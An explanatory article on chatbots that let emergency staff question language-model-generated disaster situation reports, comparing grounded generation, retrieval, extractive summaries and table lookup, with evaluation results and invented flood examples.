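# Chatbots that answer emergency staff from a generated disaster report: grounding, checking and the risk of wrong figures

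## Situation reports, chatbots and what a grounded answer is

A situation report, or sitrep, is a dated, attributed document for people responding to an emergency. It covers current needs, what others are already doing to meet them, the remaining gaps and key figures such as the numbers of dead, missing and homes destroyed. Officials have usually written these reports, but researchers now also generate them from social media posts or agency documents using language models, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT. Some systems add a chatbot that police, medics, firefighters or coordinators can question about the finished report. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists report writing and question answering as separate uses of language models in disaster response. In a system that combines them, a language model generates both the report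 and the answers based on it.

### What the report is for and who reads it

The United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) issues situation reports after sudden, large emergencies. According to OCHA's *Situation Reports*, they are meant to help coordinate the response, keep agencies from duplicating one another's work and fill gaps. OCHA's guidance page, *Situation Report (Sitrep)*, lists governments, aid agencies, donors and headquarters staff among the readers. OCHA publishes the reports frequently early in a response, until a humanitarian bulletin replaces them.

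In the United States, many readers of situation reports work in an emergency operations centre, a physical or sometimes virtual place where a city, county or state coordinates information and resources for the crews at the scene. *Intermediate Emergency Operations Center Functions* (2019), a student manual for a Federal Emergency Management Agency course, describes the core staff as emergency management professionals, joined by subject experts who include traditional first responders. They track and allocate resources, so a wrong count can lead them to send help to the wrong place. The incident commander at the scene normally makes the tactical decisions.

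The manual defines a situation report as a document containing "confirmed or verified information" and describes how staff produce one. Raw data arrive from first responders and neighbouring jurisdictions, and some will be incorrect, irrelevant or redundant. Staff compare several sources and look for anything incomplete, outdated, embellished or misleading. They then work out what the remaining data mean for the incident, select what is on the centre's list of information it needs, and update a shared picture of the emergency. The situation report records that picture, so staff have checked its figures before they appear.

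Professional reports often state the date and source of their figures. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) counted 395 as-of dates (the date on which a figure was correct, according to its issuer) and 413 attribution phrases in 56 reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, or about seven of each per report.

### Why staff would rather ask

Situation reports are long. Kumar evaluated 100 professional reports on three storms, and 56 of them ran past 20,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 words. In a fast-moving emergency, the next report may arrive before a busy reader has finished the last one. Most readers want only a small part of each report. Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that answers from a generated report on California's 2018 Camp Fire. In *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models*,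 they give the example of medics, who need a short summary of incidents in one location, and firefighters, who need to know about water sources, building layouts and access routes.

Aid organisations have the same problem on a larger scale. ReliefWeb, OCHA's online library of humanitarian documents, added 50,950 situation reports in 2023, according to *ReliefWeb and Amazon distribute life-saving insights faster with generative AI* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. ReliefWeb worked with Amazon on Ask ReliefWeb, a chatbot that people can ask about any report on the site. AWS puts the potential time saving at "hours to seconds", a vendor's estimate given without any measurement. ReliefWeb has also built a prototype that extracts key figures from reports so that other services can use them without anyone reading the full document first. The Norwegian Refugee Council built a chatbot over its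 internal documents because finding a particular policy in them took staff a long time, according to Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)*.

### How a language model writes, and why it can write a false number

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. To write, it selects one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the program on a very large body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. This process does not include looking up facts. After the words "the flood killed", a number is likely, and the model produces one just as fluently whether or not its training data contained anything about that flood.

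Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from an easier task, that of sorting statements into valid ones and errors when half are of each kind. Any language model can double as a sorter, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Failures at sorting therefore carry over into writing, and the paper proves a lower bound:

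error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the paper argues is small after ordinary training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. No pattern separates the right date from the others, so the sorting error is large, and the writing error must be large too. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts errors on at least a fifth of all the birthdays in that text. The death toll of a particular flood also has one right value, many plausible wrong ones and no rule for deriving it. The training text contains no death toll for a flood that happened this morning.

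Later training could teach a model to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations: a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input, and human raters' preference for answers that agree with them, which training then reinforces. It also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

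Those signals do not reliably reach the reader. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The questions mixed general knowledge with specialist subjects such as clinical medicine, and the models had no document to read, so the results do not give an error rate for a report chatbot. But they suggest that an officer cannot rely on an answer's tone to tell whether it is wrong.

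### What grounding changes

Grounding means making a model answer from a supplied text instead of from what it learned in training. In the simplest version, software puts the whole report before the user's question and adds an instruction to answer only from the report and to say when the answer is not there. The model then predicts the next word as usual, but with all of this text as input. If the report contains the words "340 homes flooded", 340 becomes by far the most likely number to follow a question about homes, whereas without the report hundreds of numbers would be about equally likely.

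A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-4o, the model that Belcastro and colleagues used, has room for about 96,000 words, enough to fit a 3,000-word report about thirty times. For larger collections, developers use retrieval. Software cuts the text into passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives the model only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Ask ReliefWeb works this way. The weakness of retrieval is that if the software doesn't select the passage with the right figure, the model never receives it.

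With either method, the instruction to stay inside the report is only more text in the model's input. It makes the model much more likely to give the report's figures, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training. AWS says Ask ReliefWeb's answers draw solely on ReliefWeb's reports and Amazon's Titan language models, so what those models learned in training can also affect the answers. ReliefWeb's *FAQs for Information Seekers* warns that the service can make mistakes and urges users to check results before any official use or decision.

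A statement that the supplied text does not support is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. It can occur even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. Counting letters is a particular weakness of language models because they process fragments of words rather than single letters, so this example is poor evidence of how well they copy a figure from a paragraph.

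### Faithful answers and true answers

Kalai and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or outside reality. For a chatbot that answers from a report, this gives two separate tests. An answer is faithful if the report supports it, even if the report is wrong, and true if it matches the facts of the emergency, even if the report doesn't contain them.

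In an invented example, a flood hits the town of Harnley. A generated report dated 18:00 on Tuesday gives 12 dead and 340 homes flooded, and doesn't mention bridges or missing people. In fact, at that hour 12 people are dead, 430 homes are flooded, the Mill Lane bridge is impassable and nobody is missing.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Twelve people have died." The report gives 12, and the toll is 12. | "The flood reached 340 homes." The report gives 340, but the real number is 430. |
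| **Unfaithful** | "The Mill Lane bridge is impassable." The report does not mention the bridge, but the answer is correct. | "Twenty people are missing." The report has no such figure, and nobody is missing. |

The error in the answer about the 340 homes is hard to catch because it comes from the report, and the chatbot was designed to answer from the report. A program that compares the two will pass the answer, and an officer who checks the citation will find a sentence with the same mistake.

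The answer about the bridge is right, but nobody at the desk can trace its source, and the same process could as easily have produced the answer about twenty missing people. Such answers can also make a chatbot look better in a demonstration than it is. When developers test a chatbot on a famous past disaster, the final toll may have been in the model's training data, so a correct number is weak evidence that it came from the report.

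The table is harder to apply when the facts change over time. Suppose the death toll in Harnley rises to 15 by midnight. The answer "Twelve people have died" is then false, though the report still supports it. Adding the time, as in "Twelve people had died as of 18:00 on Tuesday", keeps the answer both faithful to the report and true. The chatbot is also faithful when it abstains, for example by replying that the report gives no number of missing people, and the officer can then ask somebody who might know.

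### From the event to the decision

A figure passes through four links before anyone acts on it:

event → source material → generated report → answer → decision

- Between the event and the source material, people miscount, repeat rumours or post nothing because the power is out. Officials may not have counted yet.
- Between the source material and the generated report, the model can merge two counts of the same victims, attach a county's figure to a town, or drop the date and the issuer. In an operations centre this is where staff validate the data. A model that summarises posts has nothing to validate them against unless its developers supply it.
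- Between the report and the answer, retrieval can miss the right passage and the model can fabricate. The question can also be at fault. When Sadi and colleagues removed the person or thing that a question was about, their models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise answered, and only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or noted the missing context. An officer who types "how many missing?" without a place or a date may get a number for a place of the model's choosing.
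- Between the answer and the decision, a reader can take an old figure for a current one, or give a generated report the trust that a verified one has earned. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, belongs here.

Grounding alone can prevent only some wrong figures. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three links passes a figure on correctly 95 times in 100, independently of the others. The officer then receives the correct figure about 86 times in 100. Perfect grounding would remove errors only at the link between report and answer, which would raise that to about 90.

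### Four views and three questions

There are four views on how far to trust this chain. Belcastro and colleagues are the most favourable, arguing that staff gain speed and focus by questioning a generated report directly. In a stricter design, the chatbot shows staff only passages copied from the report and figures stored in a database. Another design keeps the generated answers but has a program or second model check every claim against the report before anyone reads it. Kumar is the most cautious, treating a report generated from social media as an unverified signal whose figures need a new, official source.

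These views differ on three questions. How useful copying and checking are depends on how often models depart from a document they have been given. How useful faithfulness is depends on why casualty and damage figures are wrong, because comparing an answer with the report can't catch a figure that was wrong before it entered the report. How much harm the remaining errors do depends on whether emergency staff, working fast, notice them.

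## The case for letting staff question a generated report

During a disaster, residents post about closed roads, collapsed buildings and power cuts, often before any agency has recorded them, and there are often more posts than an operations centre can read. Belcastro and colleagues argue that language models can turn these posts into a report for each service, and a chatbot can then give each officer the part they need.

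Report writers have to guess what their readers will want to know, and they often guess poorly. Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025), in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, cite findings that the intended readers of many reports, particularly within the United Nations, seldom read them. A chatbot lets readers ask for the information they want.

The design has another advantage, which Belcastro and colleagues do not state explicitly. The hardest step, choosing what matters among thousands of posts, happens once, before anyone asks a question. This step produces a short document that a supervisor can read and correct, and every officer then questions the same text. In the first hours there may be no verified report, so without the generated one an officer would realistically have to search the posts by hand or wait.

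### From posts to a report

Belcastro and colleagues built and tested their system on HumAID, an archive of about 77,000 hand-labelled tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. In live use, software would collect posts by keyword or location and keep those from the affected area.

Classifiers then label each post. Most are versions of BERT, a language model suited to sorting text rather than writing it. One separates news from opinion, and others identify sentiment and emotion. Another assigns one of nine categories, such as urgent needs, damage to infrastructure, or missing and found people. Another picks out posts about sub-events, specific incidents within the disaster such as a building collapse or a gas explosion. The system also labels each post by topic and by the group most likely to need it: police, medics, firefighters, media or government.

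Location is harder because few posts carry reliable coordinates. The system looks for place names in the text and tries to complete them. If a post about an event in California mentions Caffè Strada, for example, the system may add the café's street address in Berkeley. When the location is less certain, it gives only the district and city. A crew needs an address, but any street address the system adds is an inference that the witness never mentioned.

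Next, the system chooses which posts the report will draw on. The user picks the dimensions that matter for the report, such as topic or sentiment, and the classes of interest within each one. For a sample of N posts, the number that the system takes from class c of dimension d is:

N(c|d) = P(c|d) × N

Here P(c|d) is the share of all posts that belong to that class. If 75% of posts are negative and 5% are positive, a sample of 100 will contain 75 negative posts and 5 positive. Within each class, the system takes the posts that the classifier gave the highest probability of belonging to it. It does this for every chosen dimension and merges the results. One of the Camp Fire reports drew on about 100 tweets. For a report to emergency services, the system first narrows the pool to sub-event posts that mention the chosen city.

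This procedure represents smaller topics in proportion to their size, so the writing model doesn't have to find them in a long file. It also favours posts that are typical of their class. The system stores the time and author of each post, but the formula doesn't favour recent posts over old ones, or a fire chief's posts over a passer-by's.

GPT-4o then receives the sample and a prompt. For emergency services, the prompt specifies an analytical report on one city, covering the actions taken, the problems citizens reported and the tasks still to do. It sets a word limit and a date range, and requires numbered citations of the original posts, as in a bibliography. Developers can add information that the posts lack, such as escape routes, meeting points and emergency contacts. The chatbot's answers also include numbered references, which an officer who doubts an answer can check.

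### Putting the whole report in the prompt

Belcastro and colleagues say putting the entire text in the prompt may be enough when the material is small and well organised, but they recommend retrieval as it grows.

Models measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By the paper's count, GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens holds 96,000 words, or 6,400 tweets of 15 words each. At that rate, a 3,000-word report takes up about 4,000 tokens, or 3% of the window, so it needs no retrieval.

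Earlier language models had less room for a report. Goecks and Waytowich (2023) built DisasterResponseGPT, a chatbot that drafts response plans from federal guidance in its prompt, on models that could handle 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of text. A 3,000-word report takes up about 4,000 tokens, so the smaller limit would have left only about 96 tokens, or 70 words, for the instructions, the question and the answer.

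Putting the whole report in the prompt removes the search step, which could miss the right passage, and gives the model every figure along with the sentences around it. The model has to process the full report for each question, but this takes little compute when the report is 4,000 tokens long.

A text that fits in the context window can still be too long for the model to use well. Belcastro and colleagues warn that performance may decline as a prompt approaches the limit, especially with complex material. In their tests, GPT-4o covered much less of what people had posted when given every post than when given a sample, even though all the posts fitted comfortably. This is a good reason to keep a generated report short.

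### Retrieving passages, and what splitting can lose

Retrieval becomes useful when staff want to question many reports at once. The notes to OCHA's software for chatting with ReliefWeb documents give the details. The list of numbers that stands for a passage or a question is called a vector, and in the example settings it has 1,536 numbers. The software ranks the passages by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely each one's vector matches the question's:

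similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

To get A · B, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. ‖A‖ is the length of vector A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only the vectors' directions affect the score. If each vector had two numbers instead of 1,536, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (6, 8) would score 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible similarity, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. With OCHA's example settings, the software passes the five best passages to the language model and instructs it to answer only from them.

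*SafeMate* (Jiao, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency assistant for the public that uses the same formula. The assistant's passages are about 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 words.

A high score means that a passage resembles the question, but the passage may still concern the wrong place or day. Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs*, had nine non-experts judge 110 passages their system had retrieved for three crises. On average, the judges found 85.8% of the passages relevant to the crisis, so about one in seven was not.

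Splitting can also separate a figure from the words that explain it. Suppose a report on the Harnley flood includes this paragraph about a neighbouring town:

> Fire crews surveyed Westbeck on Monday morning, before the river peaked. They reached only the streets east of the bridge, where they counted 85 flooded homes. A full survey will follow.

If the software cuts the paragraph after the second sentence, the passage with the figure reads: "They counted 85 flooded homes. A full survey will follow." The town, the day and the limits of the survey are in a different passage. An officer who asks about flooded homes in Harnley could receive Westbeck's 85, because the passage doesn't name Westbeck. An officer who asks about Westbeck could receive 85 as the current total for the whole town.

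Developers often make neighbouring passages overlap to reduce this risk. The 2026 system from Decostanzi and colleagues uses four-sentence passages, each sharing one sentence with the next. In the Westbeck example, one shared sentence would restore the restriction to streets east of the bridge, but not the town or the day. Attaching the place, date and issuer to every passage before storing it would be safer.

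But those labels have to be right. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes errors in GANNET SituationHub, a retrieval system for humanitarian analysis run by Data Friendly Space. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon, because it had ingested and tagged its sources incorrectly. Its account of the occupied Palestinian territory combined Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. Its developers had to reconfigure it to work by governorate, a smaller administrative area.

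For a large collection, retrieval may still be the better choice. Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues filled in 17-field summaries of each crisis twice, once with all the documents in a single prompt and once with a separate search for each field. Nine experts preferred the version with separate searches in 62% of fields and the single-prompt version in 26%, though they often disagreed. Only the version with separate searches had citations, which the experts valued, so the result doesn't show how much the retrieval helped. A developer working with a single 3,000-word report can avoid the splitting problem by leaving the report whole.

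### Instructions for the chatbot

With either method, the model needs instructions along with the question. Belcastro and colleagues print the prompts for their reports but not the one for their chatbot. A reasonable set for the Harnley report might be:

- Answer only from the report below. Do not add anything you know about this or any other disaster.
- After each statement, give the number of the paragraph that supports it.
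- Give every figure with its place, time and issuer. If the report leaves one of these out, tell the user.
- If the report does not contain the answer, reply "The report does not contain this" and do not guess.
- If the question could refer to more than one place or date, ask which one the user means.

The third instruction would turn "85 homes" into "85 homes in the part of Westbeck east of the bridge, as of Monday morning". The last instruction is there because models often answer incomplete questions without stating their assumptions, as Sadi and colleagues found.

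It is difficult to make a model abstain by instruction alone. In the 2026 study by Decostanzi and colleagues, the system could leave a field as "Unknown" when the documents had no information on it, but the model still attached citations when it lacked the evidence to answer. In the crisis summaries, only 71.7% of the citations were at least partly relevant, and only 65.4% of the claims were at least partly supported by the sources they cited. For the short texts that explained a single cause or effect, the equivalent figures were all above 92%. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's tendency to cite sources instead of abstaining.

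*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes another chatbot, which answers questions about a survey on disaster preparedness. In one published exchange, a user asked whether people who had lived through several hurricanes start preparing earlier. The chatbot found the overall results for each of the two survey questions but no table that combined them, and declined to answer.

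A citation is only as useful as the method that produced it. In their 2025 framework, Decostanzi and colleagues correct the model's citations after it has written an answer. Their software scores each retrieved passage as a possible source for each claim:

score = 0.8 × (word overlap between claim and passage) + 0.2 × (cosine similarity between question and passage)

Word overlap is the number of distinct words a claim and a passage share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The claim "430 homes flooded in Harnley" and the passage "340 homes flooded in Harnley" share four of six distinct words, so their overlap is 0.67 even though the numbers differ. A citation chosen this way can direct an officer to the right sentence, but the officer still has to compare the figures.

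### How Belcastro and colleagues tested the reports

Belcastro and colleagues tested their reports on two hurricanes, two earthquakes, two floods and two wildfires. For each disaster, they compared a report that GPT-4o wrote from a file of all the posts with one it wrote from selected posts. They used o1, another OpenAI model, to judge how much of the posts' content each report covered, without indicating which method had produced the report. They then reviewed its judgements by hand.

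| Share of content covered | Camp Fire, all posts | Camp Fire, selected posts | Eight-disaster average, all posts | Eight-disaster average, selected posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 48% | 87% | 43% | 81% |
| Opinions | 22% | 96% | 30% | 94% |
| Sub-events in one badly hit city | 60% | 80% | 48% | 73% |

The improvement was largest for opinions, which matter more to a press office than to a fire crew. It was smaller for sub-events, which are closer to what emergency staff need. The paper reports an average gain of about 28% for sub-events, but its figures for the eight disasters average 25 percentage points. The Camp Fire test used ten sub-events in the town of Paradise, so 80% against 60% means about eight incidents against six. Results also varied widely between disasters. Coverage of sub-events rose from 47% to 98% in Miami during Hurricane Irma, but from 21% to only 46% in Houston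 during Hurricane Harvey.

The topic scores probably make the sampling method look better than it is. For the Camp Fire, o1 scored the reports against the same 24 topics that the system had already identified in the posts and could use to choose its sample. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might make better use of a file of all the posts, which would narrow the gap.

The researchers also measured how closely each report matched the posts in wording and meaning. They had no reference report, so they compared each report with a single text made by joining all the posts about the disaster. The reports from selected posts scored higher on almost every measure. But a report that repeated a widespread rumour would also score well, because the rumour would be in the reference text too.

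Twenty domain experts compared pairs of excerpts, one from each kind of report, in ten tests. They chose which excerpt had more information, which had more technical content, which was presented more clearly, which was more precise and which they preferred overall. The reports from selected posts did better on all five questions. GPT-4o also rated them higher, though it had written both versions. Neither the experts nor GPT-4o was asked to check figures against official counts.

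All of these tests concern the reports. The paper shows three exchanges with the chatbot, about deaths, destroyed homes and how police could help other services, but does not score the answers. The researchers also did not time staff with and without the chatbot, so only argument and a demonstration support their claim that it gives staff quick access to what they need.

The coverage scores matter for the chatbot because it can't tell staff about an incident that the report leaves out. On average, even the better reports missed about 27% of the sub-events. If an officer asks about one of these, a chatbot working as intended will abstain. The officer needs to understand that an incident missing from the report may still have happened.

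### What later systems measured

Later researchers have tested answers more directly. In 2025, Decostanzi and colleagues presented a framework that produces a report of questions and cited answers. It covered 13 crises using 1,117 documents from ReliefWeb, news outlets and other sources. GPT-4o wrote questions about each group of related passages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, filtered the questions and answered the remaining ones by retrieval.

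Twelve people familiar with humanitarian work checked 130 answers, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations. They judged 86.3% of the answers relevant to the question. Citation precision, which measures whether each citation is relevant to its claim, and citation recall, which measures whether a claim's citations support it as a whole, were both above 76%. Nearly a quarter of the claims could therefore lack adequate support from their citations.

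These are the most useful figures so far for judging a report chatbot, but they come from favourable conditions. A model wrote the questions from the documents, and the filter removed vague ones. An officer's questions will often be vague, and some will have no answer in the report.

The 2026 system adds a box for free-form questions. A model translates each question into a database query and supports the answer with retrieved text where it can. Eight experts gave this feature an average of 3.75 out of 5, but opinions varied widely. Nine experts rated their trust in the whole system at 6.56 out of 10 on average. The lowest score, 4, came from an expert who had followed citations to the original documents and found that the documents didn't match what the system had reported. Decostanzi and colleagues report that such errors were infrequent. The evaluation also found that the summaries don't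 show when a number was reported or how it changed, which matters for casualty figures.

Jiao and colleagues compared SafeMate with GPT-4o working without documents on 100 questions about emergency preparedness. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 5. On groundedness, the degree to which evidence supports an answer, SafeMate scored 4.12 and GPT-4o scored 2.80. Their correctness scores were almost equal, at 4.74 and 4.73, probably because a model's training data already includes general safety advice, such as closing the windows after a chemical spill. Documents should improve correctness much more for a report chatbot, because training data doesn't include facts such as how many homes flooded this morning. Jiao and colleagues have not yet tested SafeMate at scale in drills or in the field.

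The survey assistant in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* had the smallest test, with three exchanges. In one, it reported that 26.2% of people with very flexible work schedules felt no stress about preparing for a disaster, compared with 9.6% of those without flexible schedules. The researchers could trace both percentages to specific cells in the survey's tables. The test shows that the assistant can give such answers, but three exchanges are too few to show how often it gets them right.

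Of the systems in use, Ask ReliefWeb is the closest to a chatbot over a single report, since at launch it answered questions about one report at a time. AWS gives no accuracy figures for it. Andrew Alspach of OCHA told AWS that his team would analyse users' questions and how accurately the models answered them before considering questions that draw on several reports. OCHA's software records users' ratings and whether they copied an answer, which shows whether people found the answer useful but not whether it was correct. By April 2026, OCHA (2026) had added options to re-rank passages and to validate answers by their similarity to other text.

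GANNET relies on people for that check. According to Mahanta and Johnson, analysts review its output with the technical team before publication and give more attention to material that will directly affect how aid is allocated. In Myanmar, a manual review found government propaganda among the sources, and staff excluded it from the analysis. Nobody can review a chatbot's answers this way while an officer waits, but an analyst could review the report before the chatbot goes live. The pipeline that Belcastro and colleagues describe has no such step, though one would be easy to add because the report is short and fixed.

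## The case for showing only copied text and stored figures

Because nobody can review a chatbot's answers in advance, some developers argue that responders should see only passages that people have already written and figures they have already recorded. In their design, the software finds the passage or figure and shows it unchanged.

Tcaciuc, Rege Cambrin and Garza (2025) state this view most clearly in *Multi Stage Retrieval for Web Search During Crisis*. They call the risk that generative models fabricate information "unacceptable in crisis scenarios" and point out that many emergency organisations can't afford the computing power or paid services that large models need. Their own framework is extractive, meaning that it outputs text copied from the sources, whereas an abstractive system writes new text based on them.

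### How the Torino framework selects its extracts

The framework turns tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts and news articles into a daily summary of a disaster. It searches them with a list of about 50 questions drawn from an American incident report form, such as "What roads are closed?", plus 30 more. The work has five stages:

1. **Cleaning.** The software strips out hashtags, emojis and links. It deletes duplicates, texts of fewer than two words and anything containing a question mark.
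2. **Topic filtering.** It groups the remaining texts by topic and compares each group's keywords with a short description of the disaster. For the 2020 explosion in Beirut, it kept a group about tonnes of ammonium nitrate and dropped one in which people hoped that others were safe.
3. **Lexical search.** For each question, it ranks texts by the words they share with the question and keeps the best 200. A reranker, a small model that reads the question and a text together, cuts these to 60.
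4. **Semantic ranking.** It pools the surviving texts and compares them with the questions by meaning, using vectors. It keeps at most 200, reranks them and retains the top 10%.
5. **Extraction.** It takes the higher-ranked half of what remains and drops near-duplicates. Each item in the summary joins up to seven texts that answer the same question, with a limit of 500 characters.

The lexical search uses a standard formula called BM25, which adds up a score for each word q in the question:

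score = Σ IDF(q) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the text, L is the length of the text and L̄ is the average length. The settings k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. IDF gives rare words more weight:

IDF(q) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. If 600 of 1,000 posts about the Harnley flood contain "flood" and 9 contain "bridge", the weights are 0.51 and 4.66, so a match on "bridge" counts about nine times as much. Repeating a word adds less to the score each time. In a post of average length, with k₁ at 1.2, a word that appears ten times scores only about twice as much as it would if it appeared once.

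Lexical search is fast and easy to inspect, but it doesn't match the word "bridge" to a post that reads "the crossing has gone". Semantic ranking could match the two, but only if the lexical search has already retrieved the post through other words.

The cleaning stage carries a more serious risk. Tcaciuc and colleagues delete questions because a question states no fact, but people in trouble often phrase a call for help as a question. "Can anyone reach 14 Mill Lane? My mother is on the roof" would lose its first sentence, and with it the address, before the search. The topic filter also used a description of the Beirut explosion that gives at least 180 deaths and 6,000 injuries, which a live system would lack because nobody could have written it in the first hours.

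The framework does depend partly on a language model, which the researchers used to reword the questions and propose new ones. They then chose 30 of the proposals by hand. The model's words affect what the search finds but don't appear in the summary.

### The CrisisFACTS tests

Tcaciuc and colleagues tested the framework on data from CrisisFACTS, a research challenge run in 2022 and 2023 at a conference sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams received dated posts and news about past disasters and returned a ranked list of each day's important developments. They could submit either extracts or newly written text. McCreadie and Buntain (2023), in *CrisisFACTS*, explain that when information changes or goes stale, such timelines are more useful than a single paragraph to readers such as a response team starting a new shift.

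The Torino test used ten disasters from the 2023 edition, with about 21,000 to 556,000 texts each. The researchers scored the summaries with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. They compared each summary with two reference texts, one that combined the facts NIST's assessors had marked as useful and one that was the introduction to the disaster's Wikipedia page.

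*CrisisFACTS 2023*, by Buntain, Horne and colleagues, reports that NIST's assessors had also scored the original entries by hand. Useful facts earned one point each, redundant facts earned half a point, and facts that were out of date, confusing or missing a critical detail earned nothing. The final score, shown out of 100 in the table below, combines the share of a system's output that earned points with the share of all the facts that could earn points that the system covered.

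| System | Output | BERTScore against the assessors' facts | Assessors' own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torino framework | Copied | 77.8 | Not scored |
| Llama 13B entry | Written | 65.0 | 24.2 |
| Best GPT-3.5 entry | Written | 61.5 | 26.4 |
| occams | Copied | 60.0 | 11.3 |
| FM-B | Copied | 59.9 | 13.7 |

The Torino framework has the highest BERTScore by a wide margin. Its lead over the Llama entry is even larger when the summaries are compared with Wikipedia, at 72.7 to 53.6. But the assessors never saw the Torino summaries, and they scored the two entries written by language models about twice as high as the two extractive ones.

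BERTScore is weak evidence that a summary is useful. *Fast Extractive Summarization, Abstractive Summarization, and Hybrid Summarization for CrisisFACTS* (Burbank, Conroy and colleagues, 2024) describes two submissions of the occams extracts, one as copied text and one paraphrased by GPT-3.5. The paraphrase raised the BERTScore from 60.0 to 65.2, while the assessors' score fell from 11.3 to 10.9. The paraphrase was less repetitive but covered slightly fewer facts. Kumar found that among reports on three storms, those with higher BERTScores tended to be less complete.

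In the Torino results, lexical search alone scored 77.5, semantic search alone 78.0, and the two together 77.8, so the results also don't show that the sequence of searches is responsible for the lead over other systems. The lead probably comes from steps that all three versions share, such as the topic filter or the additional questions.

The assessors' four labels were useful, poor, redundant and out of date, with none for a false or unsupported statement. A fluent fabrication could therefore have received a full point, and some of the written summaries' lead may come from such points. So neither measure tests the main argument for copying, that it prevents fabrication.

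### Looking up a figure in a table

A stricter version of the design is available for numbers. Developers store every figure as a row in a table, and the chatbot may only look rows up. ReliefWeb's prototype for extracting key figures is a step in this direction. For the invented flood in Harnley, the table might look like this:

| Value | Unit | Place | Category | As of | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
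| 9 | people | Harnley | dead | Tuesday 09:00 | county coroner |
| 12 | people | Harnley | dead | Tuesday 18:00 | county coroner |
| 340 | homes | Harnley | flooded | Tuesday 18:00 | town council |
| 85 | homes | Westbeck, east of the bridge | flooded | Monday morning | fire service |

Suppose an officer types "How many houses are under water in Harnley?" A language model turns the question into the search terms "homes", "flooded", "Harnley" and "most recent". An ordinary database program finds the matching row, and a fixed template prints "340 homes flooded in Harnley as of Tuesday 18:00, according to the town council." The model chose the search terms, but the answer didn't pass through it, so it could not alter the number or drop the date. If the council miscounted and the real number is 430, the officer still sees 340, but the answer names the council as the source, so the officer knows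 whom to call.

If the officer asks about Osmere, a village with no row in the table, the correct response is "The table has no figure for flooded homes in Osmere." Developers have to handle this case deliberately. A search that falls back on the nearest match would return another town's number. A program that adds up the matching rows might print 0 when it finds none, and the officer would take that to mean that Osmere is dry.

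Westbeck is between these cases because its only row covers just part of the town. An exact search for "Westbeck" finds nothing, while a looser search finds the figure of 85 homes. That figure is helpful only if the template prints the whole place field, including "east of the bridge".

A chatbot also can't safely use the table to answer a question about the two towns together. Adding 340 and 85 gives 425, which mixes Tuesday's count of one town with Monday's partial survey of the other. A chatbot limited to lookup would show both rows and leave the officer to notice that their sum isn't a current total.

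### What copying costs the reader

Staff who ask a question usually want a conclusion, but the sources may contain only the pieces of one. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) used 480 questions and 31 paid annotators to compare the usefulness of lists of passages, answers built mainly from quotations, and answers that GPT-4 had reworded or condensed. The annotators rated the lists least useful, the quoted answers more useful, and the condensed answers more useful still.

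One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave each director's nationality but did not include the word "no". Another question was how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, and the reply consisted of nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger. Quoted answers averaged 57 words and condensed ones 33. An officer who asks "Can ambulances get from Harnley to the hospital?" could likewise receive four accurate sentences about four roads and have to work out the route.

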